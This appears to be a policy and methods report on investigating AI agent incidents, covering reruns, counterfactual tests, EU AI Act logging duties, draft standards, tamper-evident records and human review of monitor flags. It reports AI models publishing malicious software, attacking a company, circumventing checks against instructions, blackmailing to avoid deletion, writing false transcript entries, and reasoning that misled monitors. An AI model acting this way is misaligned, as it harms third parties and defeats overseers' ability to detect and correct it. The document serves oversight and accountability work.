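In resampling, the operator restarts the agent from the same point many times and counts how often it sends the email. The operator does this because a single rerun shows that the first time wasn't a fluke if the agent sends the email again, but proves very little if it doesn't.

Resampling requires the same model. A company that hosts its own model can keep a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produced. A law firm that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the release available. If the provider has withdrawn it, the firm can test only a successor, and the successor's rate is not evidence about the agent that sent tx-23.

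The starting point also affects the rate. If the operator restarts the agent late in the run, its input already contains whatever it did wrong before then, and it may continue the same behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own reruns, which began partway through the transcripts. An earlier start avoids the problem but takes more computation, and many of the runs may never reach the decision being tested.

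### Changing one suspected cause

A rate alone doesn't explain the behaviour either. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for models that secretly pursue their own goals. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A counterfactual test supplies a hypothesis and a control condition. The investigator changes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same, reruns the agent and compares the rates.

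Suppose the firm suspects that its agent sent tx-23 because nothing in the system prompt ruled out approval by chat. An engineer restarts the agent just before event 608, where it wrote that no grant had been issued, and does 50 runs with the original prompt and 50 with one sentence added: "A confirmation in the chat does not count as approval." In these invented results, the agent sends the email without a grant in 31 runs (62%) with the original prompt and 12 (24%) with the changed one.

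The difference is 38 percentage points. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each condition, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) ÷ *n*]

This gives a difference of 38 points, with an interval from 20 to 56. The missing sentence therefore matters, and much of the behaviour looks like a misunderstanding of the rule. If the agent had sent the email in 26 of the changed runs instead of 12, the difference would have been 10 points, with an interval from about −9 to 29, and the firm could not have said whether the sentence had any effect. Narrowing that interval to 10 points either side would take about 190 runs per condition. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect, because an agent that misbehaves in 2% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of doing nothing wrong in 50 runs.

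The 12 remaining emails are unexplained. The agent may have disregarded the new sentence, or the sentence may have had little influence by the time the agent acted. Anthropic found the second effect in Claude Mythos 5, the model in its most serious incident. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope was the last item before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The firm could repeat its test with the sentence placed directly before the agent's decision.

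It is also hard to change only one thing. The warning-shot post warns that a change may remove a cause only partly or affect something else as well, and that some causes matter only in combination. The firm's extra sentence might have made the agent more careful about approvals in general, regardless of what the sentence said about chats. A third set of runs, with a sentence of similar length that only asks for care over approvals, would help separate the two effects.

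Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 tested whether the model's stated belief explained its behaviour. During the incident, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief had caused the attack, evidence against it should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

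After reading a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Together, these results fit Anthropic's diagnosis of recklessness better than an honest mistake or a wish to do harm. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that it had attacked largely because it wrongly assumed it had permission.

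Investigators can also test a suspected motive by checking what behaviour it would lead to. The warning-shot post describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. Existing errors in the library blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never said that the errors should stay, which it should sometimes have done if it had honestly believed so.

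The researchers then looked for concealment by letting the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. The model didn't favour the narrower review after cheating. They concluded that it was taking shortcuts on purpose, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. The failure to find concealment is therefore much weaker evidence than the link between the number of errors and the shortcuts.

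### What the model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is not conclusive evidence of what they believed or intended. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

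Its experiments give good reasons for that retreat. Anthropic showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% when the question came as a private note.

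Incriminating reasoning may be no more reliable. The warning-shot post cites a study by Macar and colleagues of models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they did it. The post also cites Hopman and colleagues, who reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals. Someone who read only the transcripts would probably have attributed the blackmail to a survival instinct.

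Written reasoning is still useful, mainly for suggesting which causes to test, but it can also count against a particular excuse. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, so nobody can plausibly argue that it thought the company was fictional. At event 608, the firm's agent wrote that no grant had been issued, so it is hard to argue that the agent thought it had one. But that sentence doesn't show that the agent knew a chat confirmation was insufficient, and the claim that it "deliberately evaded approval" depends on that knowledge.

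Automated readers may give a model's reasoning too much weight. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's account persuaded them that nothing was real. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis of the July attack "very credulous" for the same reason, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An operator could reduce this risk by having a second judge assess the actions without seeing the reasoning.

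Investigators may also have less of this text to work with in future. The post distinguishes monitorable reasoning, which a monitor can use to predict particular facts about the agent's behaviour, from transparent reasoning, which a person can read to learn what is going on. Even if a monitor could answer every yes-or-no question correctly, an investigator would still have to think of the right questions, and many of those come from reading the reasoning.

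Anthropic nevertheless says it has more trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, which researchers have more experience interpreting, than in reruns or readings of the model's internal activity. That experience seems a poor reason for trust after the July misjudgement. Comparing conditions also has an advantage that Anthropic recognises. A language model usually grades the runs, and if it is somewhat too strict or too lenient, the error affects both conditions.

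### What METR says investigators need

Outsiders can do little of this with transcripts alone. On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an investigation should answer and the access it might require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators should be able to:

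- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments, to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For a deeper investigation, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and measure how the resulting model behaves. This counterfactual test changes the training instead of the prompt, and is presumably far more expensive than rerunning a prompt.

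Each kind of access helps answer a different question. METR wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which requires running the model. Interviews and records can show which safeguards were active. Searches of training data can help show whether training rewarded the behaviour, and further runs can test whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

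The outside investigators of the July attack could not test explanations for the research model's behaviour because they did not have the model. METR has better terms for its investigation of the Claude incidents. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The arrangement helped even before the investigation began, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that its own search had missed.

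Anthropic has given six METR researchers access to its systems close to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. All of this is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

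Even an investigator with full access may not find a cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single source. Examples of the reasoning appeared in the training runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded them. Anthropic could more easily measure how later models behaved. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to real systems.

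## What laws, standards and audit frameworks require to be kept

Investigators need the saved model version, files and full input to rerun an agent, and reviewers need the logs to check a flag. Operators keep some of this material for their own purposes, but much of the rest survives only if a law, a contract or an auditor requires it. The requirements in force or in draft in 2026 mostly cover how an AI system behaves or is developed, and none expressly requires anyone to keep a record of a flag.

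### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets logging duties for "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these systems. The first is safety components in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, law enforcement or managing workers. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it.

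None of the logging duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement took effect on 27 July and, according to National Law Review, left the core requirements unchanged.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article doesn't say what an entry should contain. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record.

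The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For these systems, Article 12 lists four minimum records: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Deployers have the same minimum under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*), which also applies only to logs they control (IAPP, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*).

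These rules would do little to preserve evidence for the flag on tx-23, the email that the law firm's document agent sent on 6 March. A tool that summarises and emails documents is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act wouldn't require a log. If it were high-risk, and six months were an appropriate retention period, the firm could delete the agent's log entry on 6 September.

Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that the high-risk system itself generates. To decide whether tx-23 broke the firm's policy, P-7, a reviewer needs both the authorisation server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log. Neither would normally fall under the duty, so the Act would leave the firm to decide whether to keep these independent records.

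The monitor's flag record has the same problem, with a possible exception. Annex III includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If the firm bought its monitor to watch employees as well as agents, the monitor could itself be a high-risk system, and its flags would be among the events it had to log. A monitor intended only for software agents would not be in that category.

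### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

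After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says the Commission's draft guidance repeats this prohibition.

The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The rule is narrower than a general duty to preserve evidence, since it covers investigations that alter the AI system and doesn't mention logs, the mail gateway or the monitor. It leaves some doubt about emergency repairs, which may erase the state that caused the harm. A provider that saves a copy first, as OpenAI did with its compromised server in July, can usually repair the system without losing the evidence.

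Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether an unreviewed flag makes a provider "aware" of an incident. If every flag counted as awareness, a detector with 8% precision would start about a dozen reporting periods for each real incident. But if a flag counted only once someone had reviewed it, a provider could delay the deadline by leaving its flags unread. A sensible reading would start the reporting period when a competent reviewer should have recognised the incident, but this would require records of when the flag arrived and when somebody first opened it.

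Article 73 gives no start date, so a provider has to work out when it applies from the Act's general provisions on application.

### Two logging standards, neither published

Providers can show that they meet the Act by following a European standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities and an information model for event logs in AI systems. It was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, according to Zhao.

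The European standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), is further from completion. CEN's draft went to the national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. It may come out sooner than planned. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let such drafts skip the final vote if the consultation vote is positive. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal was about quality management.

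The two standards are meant to work together. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a division of labour between them, and the European draft incorporates the international standard's content into its own requirements by reference.

The European draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log a missing approval as an event. For tx-31, the email whose grant log the firm lost, an entry reading "approval expected, none received" would have given a reviewer some evidence. The draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. If a flag can't be decided because a field is missing, that would be a good reason to add the field.

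If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute that harm, which may take much longer than six months.

The draft's idea of traceability is less helpful. It means being able to reconstruct the system's functioning in enough detail to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The document agent could have met both conditions on 6 March and still sent tx-23 without a grant. The draft also defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, but a vendor that advertises a log's integrity may mean only that nobody has changed it, so a buyer should ask which meaning applies.

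### Voluntary frameworks and US state laws

Outside the EU Act, most of the relevant texts are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Its controls include event logs, at least while a system is in use, but the organisation decides much of what the logs contain. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards agency NIST recommends that organisations document how they track and respond to incidents and errors, which they could do without keeping a record of a given event.

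Two newer NIST documents, which Zhao reviewed in September, are initial public drafts. AI 300-1, from July 2026, offers templates for public documentation of datasets and models. It leaves templates for whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step like the firm's. Profiles, which adapt the templates to particular settings, may add fields but can't change the basic templates. AI 200-2, from August, covers the evaluation of AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure "proxies contained in datasets" rather than what people want to know. It is useful for judging how a detector was validated, but much less useful for judging a single flag.

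A working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, covers identity management for AI agents and is more relevant to the dispute over tx-23. According to Zhao, it says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. It also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but its seven minimum audit fields leave out arguments such as the recipient. Each deployment must supply its own policy and compliance criteria. The draft's requirements apply to software that implements it and create no legal duty.

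OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends that operators log the arguments of tool calls, which fills the most important gap. An operator who followed both documents would have most of the fields that P-7 needs, but neither requires the other's fields.

The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents. The report says the practices and evidence behind the principles vary considerably in maturity.

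US state laws focus on the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

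One type of incident under SB 53 is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, which resembles the behaviour that safety monitors look for. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The false transcript entries in the July incident might meet the first condition, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. It is much less clear that small experiments with transcripts would meet the second. Deciding that would require evidence about what the agents could have done next, which the log of the false entry doesn't contain.

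### The requirements side by side

| Text and status | What to record | Who records it | For how long | Who may inspect it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | The system, as built by the provider | Recording must be possible over its lifetime | Authorities, on request | Behaviour |
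| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26; same dates | Logs that the system generates | Provider and deployer, if they control the logs | At least six months, unless other law differs | Authorities, on request | Behaviour |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, risk assessment and corrective action | Provider | No period stated | Market surveillance authorities | Behaviour, after an incident |
| prEN 18229-1, which builds on ISO/IEC 24970; both drafts | Events that the provider selects for the purposes of the Act | The system, as built by the provider | Longer if harm is irreversible | As under the Act | Behaviour |
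| ISO/IEC 42001; published, voluntary | Management records and event logs | The organisation | The organisation decides | Certification auditors | Mainly the management process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework; published, voluntary | Handling of incidents and errors | The organisation | The organisation decides | Nobody by right | Mainly the management process |
| NIST AI 300-1; draft, voluntary | Facts about datasets and models | The developer | The developer decides | The public, once published | Development |
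| NIST AI 200-2; draft, voluntary | Evaluations of AI systems | The evaluator | The evaluator decides | Nobody by right | Testing |
| IETF draft on agent identity; no legal force | Seven fields, including the requested action | Software that implements the draft | The deployment decides | The deployment decides | Behaviour and authorisation |
| OWASP list; published, voluntary | Tool calls with their arguments | The operator | The operator decides | Nobody by right | Behaviour |
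| California SB 53; in force | Critical safety incidents; unredacted originals of published documents | Developers of the most powerful models | Five years for the originals | The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports | Incidents and development |

No row in the table is specifically about flags. An operator could comply with every text in the table without keeping the detector's version, its threshold, or the passage it evaluated. A reviewer would then know what the agent did but not why the detector flagged it, and couldn't check whether the detector's earlier flags were accurate.

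SB 53 sets the longest fixed retention period, but it applies to safety documents rather than logs. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Those documents may explain how a company intended to monitor its agents, but they won't show whether an agent had permission to send a particular email. Logs might show that, but the AI Act requires them to be kept for at least six months, and most of the other texts set no minimum.

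Nor does any row require a second writer, and the tamper-evident records in the IETF draft are no substitute for one.

### Do any of them settle a flag?

Zhao argues that current guidance describes what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao had not read the two logging standards, so the argument is worth testing on them too.

Supporting the claim "tx-23 violated P-7" requires the email's recipient and attachment hash, proof of delivery, and a complete grant log for the relevant period. Article 12 names none of these. The European draft leaves the provider to identify the events, so it can't list the records needed for a policy that only this firm uses. The IETF draft goes further by distinguishing a chat confirmation from a grant, but it doesn't specify how to establish that no grant exists. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents are more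 general.

For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires a record that can be used to check a flag. Article 14(5) forbids deployers, with some exceptions, to act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the result. If a monitor flags a match because only one person checked it, a reviewer should look at that log. If the log is complete and contains only one name, the flag is probably right.

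Even here, the Act's four minimum records don't include what the deployer did after the match, although a deployer breaks the rule only by acting on the match. The system under review also produces the log, and two names in it don't prove that the two people worked separately. Zhao's argument therefore needs a small correction. The AI Act names an important record for one narrow kind of flag, but no single text in the table specifies the records, who must write them and a decision rule.

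A general law could hardly name the specific records each firm's policies depend on, like the grant log for an email policy, but it could require operators to list the records for their own policies. Zhao makes proposals in that direction, including documenting the version of each control, such as the approval step, along with the model's. Zhao also proposes binding each approval to the exact arguments it covers and adding those arguments to the IETF draft's minimum fields. With both changes, a reviewer could tell which approval software ran on 6 March and exactly what a person had approved, but could not recover the grant log that the firm lost.

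### The cost of keeping logs

The first reason operators keep fewer records than a reviewer would like is cost. Dynatrace, which sells software for collecting and analysing logs, surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports that half of the organisations drop, or never collect, an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and aggregation. Many also limit how long they keep the rest.

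Enterprises in the Dynatrace survey spent an average of about $2.5 million a year on logging tools. Two thirds said their approach now cost more than it was worth, and those running AI workloads reported sharp growth in log volume. Dynatrace has a commercial interest in companies finding their current logging expensive and inadequate, and the survey covers IT logs in general rather than agent transcripts. It is reasonable evidence that large companies deliberately discard logs, but it can't show how many safety flags go undecided as a result.

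How an operator discards entries matters as much as how many it discards. If the firm kept a random 14% of the entries in every log, the chance that both the agent's and the gateway's entries for tx-23 survived would be 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. Even if both survived, nobody could prove that a grant was missing, because its entry might have been among the 86% discarded. If the firm instead kept every entry for a random 14% of runs, including the matching server and gateway entries, a reviewer could fully check about one run in seven.

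Better still, the firm could keep the small grant and delivery logs whole and save space only on the transcripts. An agent that produces 1,000 one-megabyte transcripts a day generates about 183 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Keeping them all indexed for instant search costs more, but the firm can move old transcripts to a cheaper archive.

According to Help Net Security, the people who delete logs often work in a different team from the people who investigate incidents, and the two teams have different targets. A flag should therefore automatically trigger a hold that copies the relevant entries from every system that writes them before any scheduled deletion. The hold protects evidence only for flagged cases, so investigators of violations that the detector missed still depend on the ordinary retention period.

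### Privacy and contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

The firm's transcripts contain clients' names, medical details and legal advice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may collect only the personal data that their purpose requires and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so an operator can't justify keeping an unlimited archive because an auditor might need it later.

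Deciding the claim in advance reduces this conflict. If the firm only has to check P-7, it can delete the text of harmless emails much sooner than the recipients, attachment hashes and grants. It needs the text to check rules about meaning, but it might keep the text for a shorter time, let fewer people read it, and review its flags before the period ends.

Some customers buy access to a model under a contract that forbids the model company to retain their requests and replies. Law firms and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this. But it also means the model company keeps no second record of the exchanges, and in *Hearsay* such a record could have exposed an operator who rewrote its own ledger.

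Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs only if they control them, so the Act doesn't solve this problem. If a provider never holds the logs, the deployer has the only copy and possibly the strongest motive to change it.

The model company could provide some protection without storing any text. It could sign a hash of each request and reply, return the signature to the customer as a receipt and delete the content. If the customer later altered a transcript, it would no longer match the signature. The company would also have to number the receipts and keep the latest number for each customer, so that an auditor could detect discarded exchanges. An auditor who found receipts 1 to 611 and 613 to 900 would know that one exchange was missing, though not what it contained.

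### Redacting a record so that its hash still works

If the firm blacks out a client's name in a log entry and the log holds only one hash of the whole entry, the hash no longer matches. An auditor can't tell an honest redaction from a forgery. The firm can avoid this by hashing each field separately when it writes the entry, then hashing the results together:

field hash = H(field name, salt, value)

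entry hash = H(field hash 1, field hash 2, field hash 3, field hash 4)

H is again a hash function, and the salt is a long random number, different for each field. The entry hash goes into the chain. For tx-23, with invented four-character hashes and an invented message, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Value in the full record | Field hash | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
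| User | The account that confirmed the email | 3ad1 | Value and salt |
| Recipient | `press@example.net` | 90c7 | Value and salt |
| Attachment | Hash of the file | e25b | Value and salt |
| Message | "Attached is the file on Mrs Weber's claim" | 6f08 | Only 6f08 |

Suppose the entry hash is b7c4. The auditor computes the first three field hashes from the values and salts, takes the fourth, 6f08, as supplied, and hashes all four together. If the result is b7c4, and the chain leads to a checkpoint held by someone other than the firm, the visible fields are the ones the firm originally logged. If the firm had replaced the press address with its outside lawyer's address, the second field hash would have changed and the result would no longer be b7c4. The auditor can apply P-7 without learning Mrs Weber's name.

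Without the salt, somebody who suspected that a hidden field held the name of one of the firm's 2,000 clients could hash all 2,000 names and look for a match. When the firm has to erase a value, it should also delete the salt so that nobody can use the remaining field hash to test a guess. The entry hash will still work, but the firm will no longer be able to authenticate a copy of the message that turns up elsewhere, such as in the journalist's inbox. It therefore shouldn't delete the salt while a flag on that message is open.

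This has to be in place before the entry is written, and it protects only the copy that the firm redacts. The flag record may quote the same sentence, and the stored input to the judge may contain the whole message, so redacting only the log can leave the passage exposed. An operator who keeps quotations in flag records, as a reviewer would want, therefore needs a list of every place where a passage was copied.

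A firm could redact the one field that proves a breach and the hash would still be valid, so the auditor would see only an intact entry with a gap. The firm and the auditor should agree beforehand which fields the decision rule needs, and treat the claim as undecidable if the firm withholds any of them. If a rule depends on what the text means, someone bound by confidentiality has to read the original.

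### What an auditor needs to see

Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority obtain automatically generated logs from a provider through a reasoned request, if the logs are under the provider's control. The European Commission also lists cooperation with authorities among deployers' duties. The articles on logging give no similar right to the client whose file went to the press, or to an auditor the client hires. Their access depends mostly on the contract, and Zhao advises buyers to ask before signing whether they or their auditor can obtain the records and who writes each one.

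Logs alone are also not enough to check the people who were supposed to act on them. IAPP observes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An auditor needs the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, what should have triggered an intervention, how cases were escalated, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The auditor should also choose the evidence, since OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the July investigators was badly incomplete. The auditor can do this without reading the entire archive. The operator first hands over the Merkle root of its log. The auditor then picks entry numbers at random, and the operator must produce those entries with proofs that they belong to the log. Because the operator has already handed over the root, it can't rewrite awkward entries after learning which ones the auditor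 wants.

If 300 randomly chosen entries are all sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the log's entries are defective. The firm shows the outside auditor only those entries, with irrelevant fields redacted, instead of every client's correspondence. A second sample, drawn from the mail gateway's deliveries, would test whether the agent's log is complete.

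## Human review, appeal and the evidence each consequence needs

An auditor can sample the firm's records to check whether they are sound, but someone still has to decide what happens to the agent, and perhaps to the employee who confirmed the March email in the chat. That decision needs its own record so that others can later tell whether the reviewer checked the flag or simply agreed with it.

### What the reviewer sees and writes down

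People who approve agents' actions often get too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that approval prompts contributed to 31 of them by showing the command but not its effect. For instance, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that approvers have to keep track of the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier actions, which current interfaces don't support.

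A reviewer who examines one flag afterwards has an easier job, as long as the evidence is in one place. For tx-23, that means the recipient, the opened attachment, the text of P-7 that applied that day, and the relevant entries from the gateway's and the authorisation server's logs. The review record might then look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | A compliance lawyer, who may hold emails and pause the agent but may not discipline staff |
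| Question | Did tx-23 comply with P-7, version 3? |
| Evidence opened | Gateway entry; grant log up to 15:40 on 6 March; events 600 to 620; the attachment |
| Evidence not opened | Earlier events in the run |
| First verdict | Violation, 16:31 |
| Detector's verdict shown | 16:33 |
| Final verdict | Violation |
| Reasons | "Delivered to a press address. No grant names that recipient." |
| Dissent | A second reviewer would pause the agent, because it wrote at event 608 that it had no grant |
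| Time spent | 14 minutes, nine of them in the grant log |
| Consequence | Hold the agent's next external email; review again by noon on 9 March |

A later reader can use the entry for unopened evidence to see what the verdict covers. This lawyer didn't look for a planted instruction earlier in the run, so the verdict covers the breach but not its cause. Shi and DiFranzo propose that operators state who checks an agent's work, on what evidence, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens if the check fails. The checker's independence was clearly visible in only four of the 63 public artifacts they examined.

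The record has no field for the reviewer's confidence, because confidence seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

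Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the figures don't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Reviewers could also meet a minimum review time by leaving the window open. But if a reviewer closes a case in 20 seconds without opening the grant log, the result shouldn't count as a second opinion.

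Attention may also fade quickly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These samples are small, but a reviewer whose queue consists mostly of false alarms works in conditions much more like the second case.

### Deferring to the detector

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.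 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Training doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the group with flawed recommendations probably never read the errors.

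Flag review differs from diagnosis because the reviewer starts with a case the machine has already selected and an accusation against somebody. The nearest experiment is in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), which studied reviewers of AI-generated video ads for products. AI judges flag possible faults, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and the reviewers accept or reject each flag. On 60 ads, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the flags. Two reviewers who saw the same ads with the flags hidden marked 26% on average. One of the two had seen the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with flags and 19% without.

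The extra marks may have been correct, since product faults are subtle and people may miss them until someone points them out. The reviewer who did both rounds also grew less attentive when the flags were hidden, marking 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20. However, reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, although only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing them. The reviewed ads probably contained more faults than that set, which would explain part of the gap. Agarwaal and colleagues concede they can't tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust.

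The reviewers did reject 153 of the 187 flags for mispronounced words, perhaps because anyone can check such a flag by listening. Other research also suggests that people defer more when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. A direct link from the flag to the grant log may therefore help reviewers more than a warning to be careful.

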